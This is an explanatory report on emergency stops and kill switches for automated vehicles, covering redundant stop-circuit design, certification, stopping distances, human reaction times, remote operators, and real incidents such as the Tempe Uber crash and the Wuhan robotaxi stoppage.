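Wen and Tan tried to prevent shared failures by using two different processors. One is a fixed part of the chip, and they built the other from the chip's programmable logic. Each reads the button's two contacts, computes its own decision on whether to stop, and sends that decision to the other 200 times a second. If the messages stop or the two decisions disagree for 30 milliseconds, the processor that detects the problem enters an error state. Each also checks its own memory every millisecond, and a watchdog timer restarts a processor that hangs for 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, and these delays are short compared with a person's reaction time.

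Wen and Tan tested the design by unplugging inputs and injecting faults through software. The processors detected every fault, in both directions. Wen and Tan estimated that the self-checks catch 96 per cent of dangerous failures in one channel and 93 per cent in the other. They calculated average times to a dangerous failure of about 117,000 and 1,900 years, although the standard caps this value at 100 years. They claim performance level d based on these figures.

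The claim is a self-assessment. ISO 13849-1 awards points for protection against shared causes of failure and requires at least 65. The prototype scores 80, but 25 of those points are for resistance to electromagnetic interference, which nobody tested. Without them it would score 55 and miss the minimum. Both processors also sit on the same chip, so they share more possible causes of failure than processors in separate boxes would.

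The prototype switches lamps on a workbench and has no brakes. The design of the missing output stage matters because a processor in the error state withdraws its stop request and reports that it is unhealthy. If the brake circuit responded only to stop requests, the vehicle would drive on after a detected fault. The final stage must therefore apply the brakes on either a stop request or an unhealthy report. Its builders must also show that it is reliable, because comparing the two processors' decisions cannot reveal a fault further along, such as a stuck brake valve.

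### Why the switch can be certified

Engineers can certify the kill switch to performance level d because they can calculate its failure rate from its parts. They know roughly how often a relay or a memory chip fails, they can list how each failure affects the stop, and they can cause most of those failures on purpose to see what happens. Nobody could demonstrate that level by testing alone, because reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

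The logic is also small enough to check completely. Wen and Tan's logic has four states (starting, running, stopped and error) and eight permitted changes between them. A tester can trigger all eight in an afternoon. The button is either pressed or not, whereas a driving controller receives millions of pixel values, and there is no complete list of the situations it could face.

This argument depends on the kill switch being independent of the driving controller. If the stop logic needs the controller to pass on a message, an unknown failure in the controller can also stop the switch from working. When safety functions share a computer with other software, ISO 13849-1 requires proof that the other software cannot block or delay the safety response. A separate circuit makes this much easier to prove but requires extra hardware.

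In certifying the kill switch, the authority confirms only that pressing the button stops the vehicle within a stated distance, not that the outcome is safe.

### How far the vehicle travels

The total distance from the moment a danger becomes visible is

d = v × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t₁ the person's delay, t₂ the delay of the link, t₃ the delay before the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration. The table uses illustrative values of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds and 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road.

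| Speed | Travelled before the brakes take hold | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 16 m | 5 m | 21 m |
| 50 km/h | 26 m | 14 m | 40 m |
| 80 km/h | 42 m | 35 m | 78 m |
| 110 km/h | 58 m | 67 m | 125 m |

At 50 km/h, the car covers about two-thirds of its stopping distance before it starts to slow. Cutting the person's delay by half a second would shorten that distance by 7 metres, while better brakes, with a deceleration of 9 m/s² instead of 7, would shorten it by 3. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car reaches her after 1.1 seconds, before the person in this example has pressed the kill switch.

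A certificate can easily hide the person's delay in pressing the button. A track test normally starts the clock when the button goes down, so from 50 km/h it would record about 19 metres, less than half the real stopping distance. That figure is correct and repeatable, but the delay has to be added from later measurements of human reactions.

Delay in the link matters more at higher speeds. If congestion on a mobile network raises the delay from 0.2 to 1 second, the car travels another 11 metres at 50 km/h and 24 metres at 110 km/h. A remote stop command is therefore better suited to a vehicle that has been driving incorrectly for a while, such as one moving slowly into a closed road, than to a sudden danger.

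### Buttons for passengers

Robotaxi passengers may need to stop the car for reasons the controller cannot detect, such as a fire in the cabin or an attack by another passenger. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, recommends in its interim paper *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) that every commercial robotaxi have an emergency stop within passengers' reach. When a passenger uses it, the car should first look for a place outside the traffic lane where it can stop immediately. If there is none, it should make a controlled stop in its lane. It could then switch on its hazard lights and wait until the fleet operator lets it continue. For a long wait, it should have a way to stay stationary without power to the driving system.

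Having the car find a stopping place is sensible for a fire, but it requires a working controller. The button sends a request to the driving system, so it offers little protection when that system is the danger. A maker could cover both cases by adding a separate circuit that applies the brakes if the car has not begun to slow within, say, one second of the request.

The consortium also recommends ways to discourage misuse, such as warning labels, careful placement or a control that needs two motions. This advice conflicts with ISO's requirement for a single action that users can take without thinking about the consequences. The approaches differ because trained workers use a factory button to stop a machine that is safe when still, while children and drunk passengers can reach a robotaxi's button on a motorway. A hinged cover would deter some of them, but it would also slow a passenger who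 is frightened or has limited use of their hands.

### The European override test for parking

Few approval rules test whether a person can override an automated vehicle. One that does, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), covers cars that park themselves. It makes it possible to sell these cars in unlimited numbers, whereas the earlier scheme allowed 1,500 registrations of a type per year. While the parking system is active, the car may not exceed 30 km/h.

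The regulation includes two override tests. In one, a tester outside the moving car performs the override action and then has the car leave its risk-reducing stop, which implies that the car had halted. In the other, a person inside uses the pedals, the steering wheel or another control, and the car must then follow the strategy its maker has declared, which need not be a stop. A separate test interrupts the wireless signal between the car and the car park's equipment, and the car must handle the loss safely.

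The regulation sets no time or distance limit for an override. The approval authority decides what counts as a pass, so two authorities could accept different delays. At 30 km/h, the illustrative values above give a total of 21 metres. The distance from the override action to standstill would be easy to measure, and a limit on it would make results comparable between countries.

### Vehicles without a wheel or pedals

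In an ordinary car, the brake pedal already provides an independent stop, because it works through a hydraulic system that functions even if the driving software has crashed. American regulators have begun to allow vehicles without such controls. On 30 July 2026 they cleared Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to charge for rides in cars with no steering wheel once it has state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

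The federal brake standard requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA published a proposal to change these requirements for vehicles without manual driving controls, which could then omit the brake pedal. The stopping distances would stay the same, according to The Brake Report, a trade publication. When testing these vehicles, testers would follow the maker's own specifications instead of applying the current range of pedal forces.

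UN negotiators have drafted a similar change to their braking rules for cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026) summarises the proposal, which would let manufacturers disable the braking controls while the automated system drives and would set test procedures for vehicles without manual controls. In March, officials postponed it to the June 2026 session.

There is a good case for removing the brake pedal from a robotaxi like Zoox's, whose four seats face inwards so that nobody sits in a driving position. Finding a replacement for the pedal is difficult, though. A stopping-distance test shows that the brakes are strong enough, but not that a person can apply them if the controller fails to. The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox had offered promises without detailed evidence that its cars could operate safely. As part of that evidence, an authority could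 ask for an inexpensive track test in which a passenger stops the car by pressing a button while the driving computer is switched off.

### Protecting the remote stop command

A fleet of vehicles without pedals depends more on remote commands. An attacker can forge these commands to stop vehicles that should be moving, or block them to keep a dangerous vehicle moving.

Wen and Tan's processors add an eight-bit checksum and a running number to each message, which catch corrupted or repeated data on a short connection inside one chip. They don't prevent forgery, because an attacker who knows the format can calculate both. Wen and Tan also cite Jiang and colleagues' warning that the CAN bus, the standard network inside cars, lacks strong encryption and is open to forged and replayed messages. A secure radio link therefore protects a message for only part of its route if the network inside the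 car is unprotected.

The basic safeguard is authentication. The control station attaches to each command a code that can be computed only with a secret key, and the vehicle rejects any command with a wrong code. A counter or time stamp inside the protected message lets the vehicle reject a genuine stop command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. Each vehicle should have its own key, so that a thief who extracts the key from one car cannot command the others.

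Makers can also restrict the stop channel to stop commands, so that an attacker who breaks into it still cannot steer or accelerate the vehicle. Releasing the vehicle should require separate, stricter authorisation, and a command to the whole fleet could require two people, since stopping every car at once can itself cause harm. More generally, the EU parking regulation requires makers to ensure the availability, compatibility and security of any outside information that the parking system relies on.

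None of this prevents jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the radio signal. Because the car stops when it loses the heartbeat, an attacker can halt vehicles by jamming the signal, without knowing any key. If the car ignored the missing heartbeat, it would keep driving, but jamming would disable the remote kill switch. Some designs may reduce the harm by having the car pull over when it loses the link, if its controller still works, and by keeping a wired button on board that needs no radio.

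## Whether a person presses the switch in time

A car covers much of its stopping distance before a person presses the kill switch. That person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide to step in, and move a hand or foot. Any of these steps can fail. A safety driver who is reading a message won't see a pedestrian step out from behind a parked van. One who is watching the road may see her but expect the car to brake by itself, or may lose half a second choosing between the button and the steering wheel.

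### How long people take

Most measurements come from research on Level 3 cars, which ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or pedals. The table shows some of the average times collected in the review.

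| Situation | Kind of study | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Cars from four manufacturers | 1,143 takeovers in real cars | 1.14 s (0.83 to 3.10 s, depending on the manufacturer) |
| Many different tasks and roads | 520 cases from published studies, mostly in simulators | 2.72 s (0.69 to 19.79 s) |
| No other task, light traffic | Simulator experiment, younger drivers | 2.58 s |
| No other task, dense traffic | Same experiment | 3.52 s |
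| Phone conversation, dense traffic | Same experiment | 3.66 s |
| Reading, light traffic | Another simulator experiment, younger drivers | 3.61 s |
| Reading, light traffic | Same experiment, older drivers | 4.33 s |

The real-car figure is probably the best estimate for an alert safety driver, since manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained and watching the road. In the first simulator experiment, dense traffic added 0.9 seconds, and the phone conversation added only another 0.1 seconds. This suggests that understanding a complicated scene can take longer than breaking off a conversation.

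An average does not show how long the slowest people take. Liang and colleagues report that most drivers' times cluster around a fairly short value, while a few drivers take much longer. The younger readers averaged 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for such data, about one in 20 would need 7 seconds or more. A car at 50 km/h travels 97 metres in 7 seconds.

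Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds' warning, but Liang and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this may not be enough. Drivers also need time to complete a manoeuvre after they first touch the controls. The studies that recommended a warning time allowed an average of 6 seconds for this.

Pressing a stop button is simpler than taking over the driving, so a person may do it faster than these figures suggest. But these times are all measured from a request by the car. A controller that has failed to detect a pedestrian sends no request, and a distracted person may not react until they look up. If someone looks down for five seconds and the danger begins at a random moment in that time, it goes unseen for 2.5 seconds on average, and the takeover time is added to that.

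### When a correct manoeuvre looks like a failure

A person finds it harder to decide when to step in if the controller's driving varies. For example, a car approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h might usually start to brake 35 metres away, but wait until 25 metres in one approach out of 20. Braking at 25 metres is late but safe, because the car needs only 14 metres to stop under firm braking.

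An alert safety driver needs 30 metres to stop the car, allowing one second for her to press the brake and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold. She therefore has to act before she can tell whether the controller is late or has failed. If it has failed and she waits until the car is 25 metres from the queue, the car hits the queue at about 31 km/h. If the controller always braked at 35 metres, she would soon learn to expect that, and a car still at full speed at 34 metres would be a clear warning.

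The safety driver could step in at 30 metres every time. But if the controller really fails in one approach out of 10,000, she would brake needlessly about 500 times for every crash she prevented. Each needless stop interrupts the test and may surprise the driver behind. Safety drivers therefore learn from experience to wait, because waiting almost always turns out well.

Some errors come without any visible cue. IEEE Spectrum describes phantom braking, in which a car suddenly brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models with driver assistance. The person in the car can't anticipate it, and a stop button doesn't help because the car is already stopping. The person would have to press the accelerator before a car behind hit theirs.

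### Better controllers and less attentive people

The risk from a supervised controller depends on both the controller and the person:

harm rate = hazardous-event rate × probability that the person does not intervene in time

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use this product to analyse road tests. They argue that the two factors are linked because human performance changes with the rate of failures, so the person finds it harder to keep the tests safe as the controller improves. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

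| Controller | Hazardous events | Timely interventions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1 per 10,000 km | 99% | 1 per million km |
| Ten times better | 1 per 100,000 km | 90% | 1 per million km |
| Ten times better, with a less attentive person | 1 per 100,000 km | 80% | 1 per 500,000 km |
| A hundred times better | 1 per million km | 50% | 1 per 2 million km |

In the second row, the person misses one event in ten instead of one in a hundred, which cancels the controller's improvement. In the third row, the better controller makes the tests twice as dangerous as they were with the early version. The last row is the only one in which the controller is good enough to make up for a person who misses half the events.

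Attention would plausibly fall this way. A safety driver who covers 200 km in a shift would meet a hazardous event about once in 50 shifts with the early version, and once in 500 shifts, or more than two years of work, with the version that is ten times better. People find it hard to watch for rare events even over much shorter periods. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report an occasional double step. The double steps came every few minutes on average, yet people missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. Nobody can convert that laboratory result into an intervention rate for safety drivers, but it shows that willing people lose attention quickly.

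Makers also struggle to measure the intervention rate. To show at 95 per cent confidence that safety drivers catch at least 99 per cent of failures, a maker would have to stage 299 failures and have the drivers catch every one. Drivers who faced a staged failure in every shift would start to expect them and would do better than on the road, but staging failures as rarely as they occur on the road would make the test take centuries of working time.

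For a credible safety case, Koopman and Osyk require that the person be alert and able to respond in time, that the person handle the failure adequately, and that the controller's pattern of failures suit human supervision. Makers most easily overlook the last condition. A controller that fails rarely but gives only half a second's warning is a poor match for any person, however well trained. Car safety engineering has long relied on the driver's control of the vehicle as a main protection against hazards. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, argues that engineers need to re-examine this reliance when a person and an automated system share control. The same reliance underlies the ISO 26262 rating that can lower the safety level required of a controller with a safety driver.

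### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The best-documented failure of a safety driver occurred in Tempe, Arizona, where Uber was testing a modified Volvo at night with one operator on board. The car had driven itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a fixed route when it approached a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, combined the car's data with video of the operator. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

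| Time before impact | Controller | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she is stationary or moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
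| 1.5 s | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision; holds back emergency braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel left |
| Impact | Car travelling at 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 s later |

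Each time the controller changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving, and relied on the operator to deal with an emergency.

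The operator could take over from the controller by using the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel, or by pushing down a red knob on the centre console, all of which worked. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

A rough calculation supports this. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand. If a watching operator had taken 1.5 seconds to press the brake and the brakes had needed another 0.2 seconds, firm braking would have stopped the car about 63 metres after she began to react. To stop in time, she would have had to begin reacting about 3.3 seconds before impact, two seconds before the controller predicted a collision. She could have done this only by watching the road herself, since an alert from the controller would have come too late.

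Uber required operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. The company could review video of them afterwards but rarely did. It had also removed the second operator from each car, five months before the crash according to a Bloomberg report cited by Streetsblog (2019). The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

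### What helps a safety driver

The Tempe crash does not show that safety drivers are useless, because Uber's operator was streaming a television show and the pedestrian was in the road for several seconds. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* reasonably defends road testing. It accepts that the tests put the public at risk but compares prototypes with teenage learners, whom society also allows on the road, at first often with an adult beside them. The comparison works best for an early controller, because learners make frequent, visible mistakes that keep the adult alert, while a mature controller may make none for months.

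Attention monitoring directly addresses what went wrong in Tempe. An alarm that sounded two seconds after the operator looked down would have come about four seconds before impact, with the car 76 metres away. If she had braked within 1.5 seconds of the alarm, the car would have stopped in time. If she had needed 2.5 seconds, which is closer to the averages for distracted drivers, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 34 km/h instead of 63. But a camera can check only where a person is looking, so it would miss an operator who looks at the road without thinking about it.

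A second person in the car also helps, but like duplicated stop circuits, two people can fail for the same reason. The same glare can blind both, and each may rely on the other to watch. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and monitored their attention in real time. The NTSB said these changes began to address the failures of oversight. Uber also increased its training on distracted driving.

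Lower speed makes more difference than any of these measures. If a person takes four seconds to press the button, a vehicle moving at 10 km/h travels about 12 metres before stopping, and one moving at 50 km/h travels about 72 metres. The operator of a closed site, such as a mine or a test track, can also keep people out of the vehicle's path, so that a late stop damages equipment instead of killing someone.

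A human-operated switch therefore works well when the vehicle is slow, the person watches only one vehicle, and the fault develops over several seconds. Someone beside a delivery robot can easily stop it as it rolls towards a flower bed. An alert safety driver can stop a car that drifts towards a closed lane or keeps going after hitting a traffic cone. Neither could stop a car travelling at 50 km/h in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead.

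### Remote operators

Waymo has too few remote staff to watch each of its driverless taxis from a control room. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. An agent helps when a car's software can't determine what to do, such as how to get around an unusual road closure, and sends a request. Agents can't notice an error in a car that hasn't sent one.

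In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how they used remote staff, and all seven replied (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff help the cars, so outsiders can't calculate how busy those staff are or how long a car might wait for an answer.

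Most of these people don't have a kill switch in the strict sense. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's driverless trucks do not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that its assistants have no direct access to the controls. Motional's agents may direct a car to stop in some unusual situations, but the automated driving system still carries out the stop. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that only a US-based Waymo team that responds to crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla, however, lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

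These limits make sense because they keep attackers from driving a truck remotely and, according to the companies, the vehicles don't need a remote person to stay safe. Aurora's trucks, for instance, will pull off the motorway if nobody answers a request for advice, but this helps only if the truck has sent a request.

The data link adds delay. Companies reported average one-way delays of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Waymo reported an average of 0.15 seconds for agents in the United States and 0.25 for those in the Philippines. If the delay is the same in both directions, an agent in the Philippines sees the road a quarter of a second late, and a command takes another quarter of a second to arrive. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that half-second. May Mobility's worst case was 0.5 seconds one way. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

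Markey had also asked how long a car waits after making a request before a person starts to deal with it. The published link delays don't include this wait, which could easily be longer than any network delay if the agent is helping another car.

Remote staff also see less than a person in the car. Motional's agents can use the vehicle's outside cameras and sensors but can't see or hear inside the cabin. In *AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator* (2022), Philip Koopman warns that making a vehicle safe with a remote supervisor "is no easy thing", even when one person watches one vehicle.

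Remote staff can also make mistakes. Markey's report cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant when it passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

Some companies take fatigue seriously. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work and keeps their phones out of reach. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. Both arrangements may suit people who answer occasional requests, but 12 hours would be far too long for someone who had to watch for silent failures. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for a bill to set standards for link delay, qualifications, location and reporting.

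### Who takes the blame

If a company fits a kill switch and puts somebody in charge of it, that person is an obvious target for blame after a crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. In IEEE Spectrum, the former NHTSA adviser warns regulators that carmakers tend to blame humans when their technology behaves badly.

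The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Smart Cities Dive reported that Arizona prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

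Some of that blame was fair, since an attentive person could probably have prevented the death. Holding safety drivers responsible for distraction also gives them a reason to keep watching. But punishing the operator doesn't correct Uber's decisions to put only one person in the car, to hold back the brakes without an alert, and to leave the monitoring videos mostly unwatched.

The objection is much stronger when nobody could have acted in time. If a controller fails to brake for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, even an excellent safety driver will hit her. A company that then blames the driver for not pressing the switch is blaming them for a limit of human reaction time that it could have calculated before the test.

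Investigators can separate the two cases by working out the last moment when a typical, unwarned supervisor could have prevented the harm. If the danger became visible only after that moment, whoever decided to rely on the supervisor is responsible. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing operator inattention, and have experts review it, before the state grants a testing permit.

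## When stopping the vehicle causes the danger

Even when someone presses a kill switch in time and the brakes work, the result is a stationary car on the road. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on where the car stops. Stopping short of a pedestrian avoids a collision, but a car stopped in a fast lane is an obstacle that the next driver may not see soon enough.

### Why standing still suits a machine better than a car

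A factory press endangers people because it moves. Once it stops, a worker can free a trapped hand, nothing else is travelling towards the press, and it can stand idle for days with only production lost. Stopping some indoor machines does cause danger. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load if somebody cuts the power, and a lift that halts between floors traps the people inside. But engineers can identify these exceptions in advance, because each machine stays in one place and does one job.

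When a car stops, the vehicles around it keep moving. Suppose a car has stopped just beyond a bend, where approaching drivers first see it from 50 metres away. At 80 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 33 metres before braking and, even with firm braking, hits the car at about 58 km/h. At 30 km/h, the same driver stops with more than 30 metres to spare. Roads with these two speeds may be only a few hundred metres apart, and a stop button works the same way on both.

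### Four ways to end a drive

Designers can choose among four main end states. The more a stop clears the road, the more of the vehicle has to work.

| End state | What must still work | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at once | The brakes and whatever triggers them | Passengers thrown forward, the driver behind, then everyone who comes upon the car |
| Slowing to a halt in lane with warning lights on | Adjustable brakes, power for the lights, and steering unless the road is straight | Approaching drivers, the passengers, the crew who recover the car, anyone in an ambulance stuck behind it |
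| Pulling over | Steering, sensors to the side and rear, and software that can find a gap | Cyclists and pedestrians near the kerb, drivers in any lane the car crosses |
| Driving on to a safe place, such as the next exit or a car park | Nearly the whole controller, a map and enough charge | Everyone along the route until the car arrives |

A person presses the kill switch after losing trust in the controller. If stopping in place would be dangerous, the car needs a second system that can steer it to the kerb without the controller.

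The best choice depends on what went wrong. If a car has lost its data link, its sensors and steering usually still work, so it can drive to a parking place. A car that has just mounted a kerb for no reason should not drive another hundred metres. A car should not move at all if somebody may be lying under it.

### What sudden braking does

Passengers in a robotaxi may be unbelted, and those in a shuttle may be standing. In February 2020, an automated shuttle made by the French company EasyMile braked suddenly in Columbus, Ohio, at about 7 miles per hour (11 km/h), and a passenger fell from her seat and was hurt. NHTSA then suspended passenger service on the company's shuttles in ten states. A false alarm that triggers the brakes can therefore injure someone even when the vehicle is moving slowly enough to pose little danger otherwise.

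Hard braking also leaves less room for the driver behind. If two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, the gap between them is about 14 metres. Suppose the front car brakes at 9 m/s² and stops in 11 metres. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the second car hits the first at about 43 km/h. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the second car stops with about three metres to spare.

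Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, a car that has to stop by itself should slow at no more than 4 metres per second squared and must switch on its hazard lights. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 24 metres to stop, compared with 11 metres under hard braking, so it could not stop in time for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead.

### The Cruise car that moved again

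In the four events that follow, fallback software, a fault or the surrounding traffic stopped the cars, and nobody pressed a kill switch. The events are still useful evidence because a kill switch leaves a driverless car in much the same condition, stationary and often in a lane, with nobody on board to drive it away.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. According to the suspension order that the California Department of Motor Vehicles issued three weeks later, the car then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. It moved about 20 feet (6 metres), reached 7 miles per hour and stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

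The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car therefore tried to clear the lane, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. Cruise had already recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind.

In this case, an immediate, latched stop would have been safest, and pulling over caused the harm. A person with a kill switch would have had little chance to prevent it, since a car that speeds up to 7 miles per hour and then slows again covers 6 metres in about four seconds. A hold that engages automatically after any contact with a person, and stays on until somebody has looked under the car, is better protection. The drawback is that some cars will block a lane after a harmless bump.

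San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, points out that police must be able to trust that a stopped driverless car will not move off and injure someone. Without a clear sign of whether the car can move, an officer may have to get a remote assistant's attention and ask for a window or door to be opened, while staying alert in case the car has not recognised the order to stop. A standard external light that showed when the car could not move would be a cheap addition to any kill switch.

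### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars that stopped with their hazard lights blinking and failed to cross a junction. In other videos, the cars stopped in the middle of a junction and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening.

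Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the company said some cars "remained stationary longer than usual" because of the scale of the outage. It later wrote in a blog post that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that Saturday, but that they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm a decision, and a surge in these requests created a backlog.

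Each car's caution was reasonable on its own, since a car that waits 20 seconds at one dead traffic signal for a remote agent's answer does little harm. But if 500 cars ask at about the same time and each answer takes a minute, Waymo's 70 or so agents need about seven minutes to clear the queue. The last cars in the queue stand still that whole time, and the traffic behind them makes the next junction harder to cross.

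### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The largest of these events involved Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, which runs about 1,000 cars in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer put the number of taxis at 100 or more. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours.

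Police reported no injuries, but accounts differ on whether there were collisions. EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) states that there were no accidents. But ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) describes a driver who could not avoid a robotaxi stopped on an elevated road. The front of the driver's car was badly damaged, and the authorities ruled that both sides shared liability. CarExpert cites at least three accidents. These specific reports are more convincing than EFE's general denial. Three collisions among about 100 cars would mean that roughly 3 per cent of the stopped cars were hit within a couple of hours, though both numbers are uncertain.

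In their notice, the police gave a "system failure" as a preliminary finding but did not specify which system. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central system than had a driving software failure. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, presents a lost cloud connection as the established cause but gives no source. A recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, which fits this theory but may have been a standard announcement.

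On 2 April, the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. In late July, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, noted that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go's cars were taking passengers again in some outer districts, but that the company had still not explained the fault or the repairs. The lost connection remains a plausible guess until someone publishes the cause.

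One man, stuck on an elevated part of the ring road, told Wang that his car pulled off the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. If he is right, the car could still steer and drive, and it had stood in traffic because of how its response to the fault was designed. Another passenger, quoted by FintecDaily, saw a message saying to stay belted in and wait five minutes for staff. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. The commentary on the news portal claims that the SOS buttons gave no effective help. Both accounts may be true of different cars, since a call centre that can handle a few emergencies will not cope with a hundred.

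If a lost connection did stop the cars, the case matters for the design of remote kill switches. Stopping whenever the heartbeat signal ceases is sensible for one car, but across a fleet it turns a network failure into a mass stop. As with jamming, cars whose own checks find nothing wrong could instead pull over and rely on a wired button in the meantime. A deliberate stop command would still brake them immediately.

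### Fireworks and flat batteries

On 4 July 2026, crowds and traffic overwhelmed the roads around a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). In a letter to the state, Mayor Lurie wrote that driverless cars had also got stuck in travel lanes and that city shuttle buses were trapped in the gridlock.

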